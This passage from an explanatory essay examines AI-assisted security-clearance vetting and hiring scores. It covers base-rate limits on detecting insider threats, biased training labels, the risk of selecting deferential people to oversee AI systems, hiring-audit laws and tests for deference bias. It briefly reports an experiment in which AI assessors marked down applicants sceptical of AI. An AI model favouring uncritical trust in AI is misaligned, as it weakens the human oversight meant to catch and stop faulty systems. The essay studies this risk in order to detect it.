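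One automated step, eAdjudication, is already routine. A program applies fixed rules to an investigation file and automatically approves clean cases, according to OPA, the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics. DCSA's *e-Adjudication* describes the service as available for Tier 1 and Tier 3 cases, which cover low-risk jobs and clearances up to Secret. The rules are so strict that the program refers many people to human adjudicators who then approve them, and OPA tested eight changes to reduce these false alarms. The program can't reject anyone, and because people wrote its rules, it hasn't learned a preference from past staff.

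Newer tools may be different. In June 2026, Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at DCSA, told a conference that he wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them to a human analyst with a package of evidence, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. Nehmer did not name the AI systems, so outsiders can't tell what the decisions are. They could include questions with a checkable answer, such as whether two court records belong to the same person, or questions without one, such as whether an argument with a supervisor suggests unreliability.

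Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) make a similar distinction in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, a review of AI for nuclear sites that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published in May 2026. They separate software that finds specific issues in a person's records from software that gives the person an overall risk score. An evaluator can verify whether an issue exists, but a judgement of overall trustworthiness is "fundamentally subjective", which leaves much more room for bias.

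Agencies also watch people who already have access, looking for "insider threats" such as theft or sabotage by staff. James Shappell, who directs DCSA's insider-threat centre, told a webinar that the agency was combining its data with checklists that professionals use to assess the risk of violence or radicalisation, MeriTalk reported. He stressed that a human would stay involved. According to Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*, DCSA is designing a single automated platform to combine insider-threat data, continuous-vetting alerts and personnel analytics.

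It is less clear how much polygraph interviews now use AI. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) found declassified slides and earlier statements about AI tools that analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. DCSA replied that its current polygraph research uses no language models and no analysis of voices or facial expressions. It did not address other models in the slides that look for deceptive patterns in speech and writing.

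### Why trust is harder to learn than job performance

A firm learns within months how long its recruits stay or how much they sell, but an agency may employ people for decades without learning which of them would betray it, because very few ever do. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reports one known major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history.

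Suppose an agency has 100,000 staff, 10 of whom are betrayers, and uses a test that is better than any real one is likely to be. The test flags 90% of betrayers (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

A person flagged by the test has less than a 1% chance of being a betrayer. The test classifies 99% of the staff correctly, but clearing everyone would be correct for about 99.99%. For half the flagged people to be betrayers, the test could flag only about one innocent person in 11,000.

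Continuous vetting repeats the test every year. If its mistakes were random each time, it would flag nearly 10% of innocent staff at least once in ten years. If the mistakes depended on lasting traits, such as an unusual manner or a habit of arguing, the same 1,000 people would come under suspicion every year.

The panel considered a hypothetical polygraph, more accurate than any in use, set to catch 80% of spies in a workforce where one person in 1,000 is a spy. It would wrongly accuse about 200 people for each spy it caught. A failed test is much more likely to be correct for criminal suspects, because many of them are guilty. If a less accurate polygraph catches half of all liars and half the suspects are guilty, a suspect who fails has an 81% chance of lying. An employee who fails the same test has a 0.4% chance of lying if one employee in 1,000 is a spy. The panel noted that the same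 arithmetic applies to any other test of similar accuracy, so it would also apply to an AI model that was about as accurate.

Screening can still be useful despite these numbers, because a flag can lead to an investigation instead of a dismissal. An agency might be willing to investigate 1,000 people to find nine saboteurs, but it would then need other means to tell the nine from the rest. The panel also warned that false accusations damage morale and drive away valuable staff, and that passing a test can create a false sense of security. An agency can accuse fewer people by setting a more lenient threshold, which may still deter some spies but will miss most of those it doesn't deter.

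Ten betrayers are also far too few to train or check a model. Even if a model caught nine of ten known betrayers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 56% to almost 100%. Uncaught spies appear in the data as trustworthy employees, and people denied a clearance have no recorded outcome because they never had access to secrets they could betray.

Baweja and colleagues conclude that AI "should not be used for prediction of insider threat" and should only supply information to professionals. They still list risk scoring as a possible use, though they call its performance a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle. A risk score that an adjudicator reads is hard to distinguish from a prediction, so an agency could technically follow this advice and still rely on predictions.

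### What models learn from instead

When there are too few known betrayals to learn from, a developer needs another label and can treat unusual behaviour as suspicious. The software learns what is normal for a site and flags people who differ from it, for instance by entering a building at unusual times or using the network in unusual ways. This can catch someone who copies thousands of files at night. Baweja and colleagues warn that it can also flag cultural differences and neurodivergent behaviour, and that managers could use such monitoring for retribution.

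If the software reads emails or personnel records, people who often object may also appear unusual. Suppose a tenth of the 100,000 staff often object, and the software wrongly flags 4% of them but only 0.67% of everyone else. Its specificity is still 99%, but it wrongly flags objectors six times as often as their colleagues, and they make up 400 of the about 1,000 innocent people flagged.

Another option is to train the model on past adjudications, which are plentiful. The model then learns the adjudicators' habits, as the St George's program learned the selectors'. Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process*, identify three habits that could disadvantage Black applicants: preferring people like oneself, noticing mainly what confirms a first impression, and judging individuals by the average for their group. They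 warn that algorithms could pick up these biases. Their study was exploratory and had no outcomes by race, because nobody collects data on race during the clearance process.

The existing outcome data are more reassuring. A study of Navy personnel, available through OPA, compared five outcomes, including denials, suspensions and security incident reports, and found no conclusive differences by race, ethnicity or sex. It attributes this to a process that is highly standardised, mostly hides applicants' identities and always includes a legal review. If that is right, past clearance decisions may be better labels than ordinary performance ratings. *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking applicants to volunteer demographic information for a separate analysis, which would help settle the question for race and sex but not for deference, which nobody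 records.

GAO examined 305 simple summary statistics from seven agencies, such as the number of people with clearances and the time decisions took, and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. The errors were in figures used for oversight, not in the files adjudicators read, so individual decisions may still have been sound. But overseers who can't rely on a count of clearances will have trouble spotting a slow change in the kind of people who get them.

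A developer can also ask experts what a dangerous employee looks like. Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues (2010) did this in *Identifying at-Risk Employees*, working at the same laboratory that later published the warning against prediction. They chose 12 warning signs that managers can observe and built a model from the judgements of human-resources staff. Ten other people, nine of them human-resources professionals, then ranked the signs and rated invented employees.

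On average, the ten ranked "disregard for authority" as the most important sign, followed by disgruntlement. "Lack of dependability", which the researchers defined partly as being "unworthy of trust", came tenth. An employee whose only fault was disregard for authority got an average risk of 47 on a scale from about 0 to 100, while one who was both self-centred and undependable got 26.

Disregard for authority is a reasonable concern. The researchers' definition includes people who feel that rules apply only to others, and such people might well mishandle secrets. They also cite a study in which 85% of insiders who attacked their organisations had a grievance beforehand. But far more people have grievances than attack anyone. The experts estimated that 2.5% of staff are seriously disgruntled in a given year, which would be 2,500 people in an organisation of 100,000. Even if all 10 betrayers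 were among them, they would make up only one in 250 of the disgruntled staff.

The finished model explained about 60% of the variation in the ten people's ratings. Greitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this measures agreement with opinions, and that testing the model on real betrayals would take a long-term study. An organisation could therefore have a model that accurately reproduces its managers' shared belief without knowing whether that belief is true.

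The model also gave clearly higher scores to anyone with at least one of five signs, which included disregard for authority and difficulty accepting feedback. Greitzer and colleagues suggest that this gap could be a natural threshold for closer monitoring. The experts estimated that 7.5% of staff seriously disregard rules in a given year, so that sign alone would put 7,500 of 100,000 people under closer watch. Managers would then notice minor faults in these people that they would miss in others. As in the earlier example of police patrols, the next model could overestimate these people's wrongdoing because they had been watched more closely.

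### Could vetting select deferential overseers?

Automated vetting could make an agency's staff more deferential over time, though nobody has shown that this has happened. If an agency trains a model on the staff it has trusted, and many of those who objected have left or have disputes on file, the model would learn that trusted people rarely object. An AI assessor might also mark down applicants who are sceptical of AI. The agency would then gradually hire more deferential people, some of whom would go on to judge later applicants and prefer people like themselves.

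The stakes would be high if the same process chose the people who supervise powerful AI systems. Part of their job is to stop a system when something looks wrong, perhaps against the advice of their superiors and the system itself. The process would have selected people who find that unusually hard. This concern depends on how good the evidence is for each step.

The evidence that agencies train models on data about staff they trusted in the past is weak. Companies sell software for risk scoring and for detecting unusual behaviour, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency plans to analyse more of its data automatically. But the government's eAdjudication system uses written rules, and no public document shows a US agency using a model trained to recognise people like those it trusted before.

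The evidence that objectors are missing from the records, or look bad in them, is also weak. Studies of ordinary workplaces link giving warnings to lower performance ratings, and the experts in Greitzer and colleagues' study treated disregard for authority as a danger sign. But nobody has published figures on whether cleared staff who object leave sooner or lose their clearances more often.

There is strong evidence, including from the health-care program and St George's, that models copy a consistent skew in their labels, but there is no evidence that a deployed model has copied a skew involving deference.

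The experiment by Mao and colleagues is strong but narrow evidence that AI assessors mark down scepticism about AI. It is weak evidence about vetting, because a clearance file contains far more than a self-introduction. DCSA also says its polygraph research uses no language models, though that statement doesn't cover other parts of vetting.

There is no evidence that the people selected would then favour deferential newcomers. Adjudicators go through vetting like other federal employees, and Piquado and colleagues think adjudicators may prefer people like themselves. But they are a small, specially trained group, and most people who get a clearance never decide on anyone else's.

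The last step in the argument is that deferential people would be worse at overseeing AI. Baweja and colleagues point to a large body of evidence that people in general rely on AI too much. But there is no evidence that people who defer to a boss rely on AI more than others do, and the two tendencies may be unrelated. Mao and colleagues' simulated boards can't settle this because they contained no people.

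The argument doesn't need every step. If agencies trained screening models on skewed records, the first group they selected would already be too deferential, whether or not that group later judged anyone. An AI assessor could also favour trust in AI even if the agency's own records were fair. The feedback loop mainly affects how far the problem would go. Both routes need the last step, however, which is one of those without direct evidence.

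### Objections

The official criteria for a clearance name specific risks, and disagreeing with a boss isn't one of them. This is a safeguard, because an adjudicator who wants to deny a clearance has to connect the facts to a guideline, which is more than most supervisors have to do when they fill in a rating.

The guideline on personal conduct is broad. It covers "disruptive, violent, or other inappropriate behavior", unwillingness to comply with rules, and adverse information that no other guideline mentions. A hostile manager could describe a justified objection as disruptive. But complying with rules is different from obeying a person. A cook who refuses a head cook's order to serve spoiled chicken is following the food-safety rules that the head cook is breaking. An adjudicator who knew the full story should prefer this cook to one who obeyed, but a model given only "dispute with supervisor"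 would not have the information to do so.

The guidelines also require trained people to make the decision. EAdjudication is a partial exception, but it only approves people. Under the guidelines, an agency may not take adverse action based on an examiner's reading of polygraph charts without other significant information. Agencies could apply the same limit to AI scores.

How much a human decision helps depends on what the human sees. Nehmer hopes that an analyst who reads the AI's evidence will find "exactly the conclusion" they would have reached. Such ready agreement may mean that the conclusion is sound, or that the analyst never saw the facts the software left out. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who saw biased recommendations mostly followed them.

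The guidelines also provide for review when an agency denies or revokes a clearance, and DCSA describes how to appeal its final decisions. Appeals should correct some mistakes and make adjudicators more careful. But if an employer's screening model rejects an applicant before anyone sponsors a clearance, the applicant has no clearance decision to appeal. Appeals also don't correct a tendency to approve too many deferential people, because people appeal only denials and revocations.

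US law protects people who report wrongdoing through approved channels, and agencies may not take away a clearance in retaliation. An agency that deliberately screened out whistleblowers would take a serious legal risk. The protection is less useful against a model that has learned to score agreeable people higher, since it would be hard to prove that one report had lowered a score. It also covers only reports of wrongdoing, but much of an overseer's work would be ordinary disagreement, such as arguing that a system needs another month of tests.

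Positions of trust require some deference to lawful authority. People with access to secrets have to keep them even when they think a policy is foolish, and an employee who follows only their own judgement may be the kind of person vetting is meant to stop. The same applies to people who oversee AI, since someone who shut down a hospital's system on a hunch, despite a sensible instruction to wait, could harm patients. An agency may therefore be right to prefer people who accept lawful decisions they dislike, but some of the people who look like this on file would accept an unlawful order just as readily.

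## How to test whether a trust score measures deference

The best-known legal check on hiring software, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, would not detect a preference for deferential people. It requires employers to have an independent bias audit every year for automated tools that screen job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the audits measure only that kind of bias, and only for those groups.

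Suppose half the applicants in every group are deferential, and a trust score passes 60% of them but only 30% of the others. Every group then has a 45% pass rate, so the published audit shows no gap between groups. The employer must also tell candidates which characteristics the tool assesses, but an employer that believed the score measured trustworthiness would write "trustworthiness" and not mention deference.

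Even for race and sex, the city has enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When they made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

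The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to look for violations nobody had complained about or to study why so few people complain. The 32 companies had all published audits, so the review could not find employers that had published nothing. Gerchick et al. (2025) found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the others may not have had to publish one, since the law applies only if the tool's output outweighs every other criterion or overrules human judgement.

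### What the newer laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem, because Article 10 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to state what their training data "are supposed to measure and represent". The European Commission's examples of such systems include software that ranks applicants by comparing them with past hiring data and software that gives them risk scores in background checks. Having to write that supervisors' ratings measure trustworthiness might at least lead a developer to question whether they do.

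Developers must also look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. One could argue that marking people down for objecting harms their freedom of expression, but the article doesn't mention deference. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers of systems that keep learning while in use to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible.

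These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), so a lot of security vetting would fall outside it.

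American states have mostly chosen to require notice and explanation:

- **Connecticut.** Since 1 October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination can't defend itself by pointing out that software made the decision. Schwartz (2026), in *Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*, explains that the state's civil rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Employers need not tell applicants how a tool assesses their data until 1 October 2027.
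- **Colorado.** In May 2026 the state replaced an earlier law against algorithmic discrimination with one that Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes as centred on transparency. From 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), rejected applicants can ask for an explanation, correct factual errors and request a human review.
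- **California.** Rules in force since 1 October 2025 confirm that automated decisions can break the state's discrimination law. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) says they define "proxy" and make employers keep the data for four years, but the harm must relate to a protected characteristic such as race or disability. Governor Newsom signed more laws on 30 September 2026, including what Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, calls the first US ban on firing decisions made by AI alone.

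US law gives some protection to union activity and to people who report wrongdoing. Connecticut's new act, for example, protects employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But none of these laws makes a general readiness to question instructions a protected characteristic, so an employer that wants to know whether its trust score penalises this readiness will have to test for it on its own initiative.

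### Changing one event in a file

The cheapest test is a version of the paired-résumé experiment. An investigator takes 1,000 real applications from cooks and writes two versions of each. In one, the cook once refused to serve chicken that had been left out overnight, and the owner later agreed. In the other, the cook noticed a faulty fridge and got it repaired, which also reflects well on the cook but involved no disagreement. If the score measures trustworthiness, the version with the refusal should score at least as high as the other.

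A model with no preference would favour each version in about half the pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so chance would rarely move it more than 3.1 points from 50%. If the model truly favours the objector in 45% of pairs, the test has an 89% chance of detecting the preference. If the true share is 48%, that chance falls to about 24%, and the investigator would need nearly 5,000 pairs to raise it to 80%.

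Logistic regression needs far fewer pairs than a language model does. In logistic regression, a given change in the features moves everyone's weighted sum by the same amount, so a single pair shows whether the change raises or lowers the score. A language model may score the same event differently in different files.

The share of wins can make a tiny preference look large, as forced choices do, so the investigator should also count how many applicants cross the cut-off. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants pass only without the objection and 10 pass only with it. The objection then lowers the pass rate by three percentage points, which is more than four standard errors from zero.

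A thousand pairs that all use the chicken story mostly show how the model reacts to that story. The investigator should use many events, written by different people. If the result typically varies by 5 points from one event to another, using only ten events adds an error of about 1.6 points (5/√10).

Some files should also describe a cook who objected and was wrong. If the model marks down both objectors equally, it is penalizing disagreement regardless of whether the cook had good grounds. In a separate set of files, the cook should overrule the stock software instead of the head cook, since people who defer to a boss may not defer to a program.

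The test takes little work beyond the writing, but the vendor has to let someone run the model. It works only if there is text to edit, so it can't be used on a tool that scores how people play games. It can also miss a model whose scores don't change with the objection but are higher for the way deferential people write, with words such as "assisted" and "supported". Mao and colleagues did a similar experiment with doubts about AI rather than objections to a boss, and found that a penalty is easier to detect than to remove.

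### Comparing the score with honesty and compliance

A second test works for any kind of tool, including games. The investigator measures honesty and compliance separately in a few hundred people and checks which correlates more strongly with the score. The investigator could measure honesty by paying people a small amount to mark their own quiz, while keeping a copy of their answers. To measure compliance, the investigator could have a supervisor tell them to sign a stock list that contains an obvious error.

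The comparison can mislead if one measure is noisier than the other. Suppose the score correlates at 0.5 with both traits, but the honesty measure has a reliability of 0.25 and the compliance measure 0.81. The observed correlations will be 0.25 and 0.45, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the score mainly tracks compliance. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability brings both back to 0.5.

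The correction also increases the sampling error. With 300 people and two unrelated traits, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 0.12. The gap of 0.42 in the original two-trait example, where the score correlated at 0.30 with integrity and 0.72 with deference, would show up clearly, but a gap of 0.2 probably wouldn't. The investigator also has to estimate the reliabilities, which usually means measuring people twice.

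This test is more expensive than editing files, and it requires misleading participants, so it needs an ethical review. The participants should be applicants, including some whom the score would reject. People already hired all have high scores, so testing only them would shrink both correlations. Someone who marks a quiz honestly might still take a large bribe to reveal secrets, and no employer can ethically test that with real ones.

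Bègue and colleagues did roughly half of this test when they compared obedience in the game show with personality scores. They did not measure honesty, and they had no screening score.

### Labels that supervisors don't write

An employer could also check the score against events that don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, such as reports of wrongdoing that an independent investigation later upheld. The people who made those reports noticed a problem, spoke up and were right, so a good trust score shouldn't rank them below colleagues in the same jobs.

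If 1% of a firm's 10,000 staff report something in a year and investigators uphold half the reports, the firm has 50 cases, which is too few to train a model but enough for a rough check. The average score of 50 people has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations, so a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations would be barely detectable. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest a similar approach, collecting true outcomes for a small group.

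The colleagues who reported nothing are harder to interpret, because most of them probably saw no wrongdoing. A better test would compare people who reported a fraud with people who knew about the same fraud and kept quiet, but a firm has to investigate thoroughly to learn who knew. The investigators must also be independent of the managers being reported, or the label will again reflect what managers like.

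The most serious risk is to the people who report. Linking their names to a score creates a list of whistleblowers, which a hostile manager could misuse, and people who hear about the list may stop reporting. A trusted outsider could do the matching and give the employer only the averages. Where reports are anonymous, as in the channels that Connecticut requires the largest AI developers to set up by January 2027, there may be no names to match.

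An employer would need to collect upheld reports for years before it could attempt a repair like the one in the health-care program. It is unclear whether any employer has tried.

### Admitting a few people at random

The checks so far don't show how rejected applicants would have behaved in the job. To find out, an employer can hire a few people at random from those who meet the basic requirements and compare their behavior with that of the people the score selected.

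Suppose a firm hires 500 people a year, 25 of them at random. In the two-trait example, people selected by the score averaged 0.52 standard deviations above other applicants in integrity and 1.27 in deference. If the firm measures both traits with the example's reliabilities, 0.25 and 0.81, it will see gaps of about 0.26 and 1.14, each with a standard error of about 0.2. The firm would therefore discover within a year that its score selects deferential people, but it would need about four years to confirm that the score selects for integrity at all.

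Giving up 25 places would lower the average integrity of that year's recruits by less than 0.03 standard deviations. The risk is much greater where one bad hire can do great damage. An agency should not grant access to secrets at random, but it could let a few rejected applicants through to the next stage of vetting, where people would examine them as thoroughly as anyone else.

Supervisors' ratings are no use as the outcome here, because supervisors who like agreement would rate the random recruits lower.

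Cowgill's field experiment had a random element, and Li and colleagues used an uncertainty bonus to simulate a more targeted approach. Neither study measured deference.

### Following recruits over the years

Feedback loops work slowly, so an employer also needs to compare one year's recruits with another's. Each new group could take the same anonymous questionnaire or exercise in its first week, before the workplace has changed anyone's habits. The results must never affect anyone's career, or people will give the answers they think the firm wants.

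In the example where selected people became the next managers, mean deference rose from 0.43 to 0.67, 0.78 and 0.84 over four groups. If the firm recruits 200 people each time and measures deference with a reliability of 0.81, the first rise is about two standard errors, the second is only one, and the third is smaller. A firm that compares each group only with the one before would soon conclude that deference was not rising. The fourth group differs from the first by more than three and a half standard errors, so the firm should always compare new groups with the oldest one, ideally recruited before it began using the model.

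Applicants should take the same questionnaire. If recruits become more deferential but applicants don't, selection is probably the cause. If both groups become more deferential, the firm may have discouraged outspoken people from applying, or a weak job market may have made everyone more cautious.

The questionnaires are cheap, but the firm has to repeat them for years, and it may have replaced the model twice by the time it learns whether the score measures deference. California's requirement to keep automated-decision data for four years could help, because an investigator could run old applications through a new model. Pymetrics' game results show that a vendor can collect data over several years, but it is unclear whether any employer has tracked deference this way.

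### Can applicants and models fake independence?

If employers start to reward stories about justified objections, applicants will supply them, and a language model can write a convincing one in seconds. People who are keen to please may be among the first to claim independence, because they are good at working out what an employer wants to hear. Similarly, in the experiment by Bocchiaro and colleagues, far more students predicted that they would report an unethical request than actually reported one.

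When applicants describe a past objection, an employer can ask for details that someone else can confirm, such as an inspector's report. This protects against invented stories but disadvantages honest applicants who have no written record, or whose only witness is the boss they annoyed by objecting. Exercises that include a deliberately bad order are harder to fake, at least until applicants learn to look for it.

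If a vendor adjusts its screening model until it passes the paired-file test, the model may just learn to reward the kind of sentence the test uses. It could still favor deference in other cases, for example by marking down someone whose file says "frequent disagreements with management". The investigator should therefore keep some of the test events secret and write new ones for each round, partly in the words that hostile supervisors use.

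### Selecting for dissent would create another proxy

An employer that tries to avoid deference by preferring people who object a lot may end up with defiant staff instead of deferential staff and be no better at finding honest people. In the two-trait example, suppose supervisors dislike deference as much as they liked it before, so the rating is 0.8T − 0.6D. The best score then correlates at −0.72 with deference, and its correlation with integrity is still 0.30.

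A record of objections also partly reflects financial security, because the risk of losing income deters people from speaking up. Someone with savings takes less of a risk in defying a boss than someone whose visa depends on the employer. A model that rewarded past objections could therefore favour wealthier applicants, and might produce the racial gaps that the New York audits are meant to find.

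It makes more sense to look at whether people object to the right things. Suppose three cooks each receive 20 reasonable orders and 20 bad ones:

| Cook | Bad orders refused | Reasonable orders refused | Total refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 16 | 1 | 17 | 15 |
| Contrary | 18 | 18 | 36 | 0 |
| Deferential | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking the cooks by total refusals would put the contrary cook first, and ranking them by obedience would put the deferential cook first. Only the difference between refusals of bad orders and refusals of reasonable ones identifies the cook who can tell the two apart. But few jobs supply 20 bad orders per person, so an employer would have to stage most of them, and staff who knew that some orders were tests might start refusing reasonable ones to be safe.
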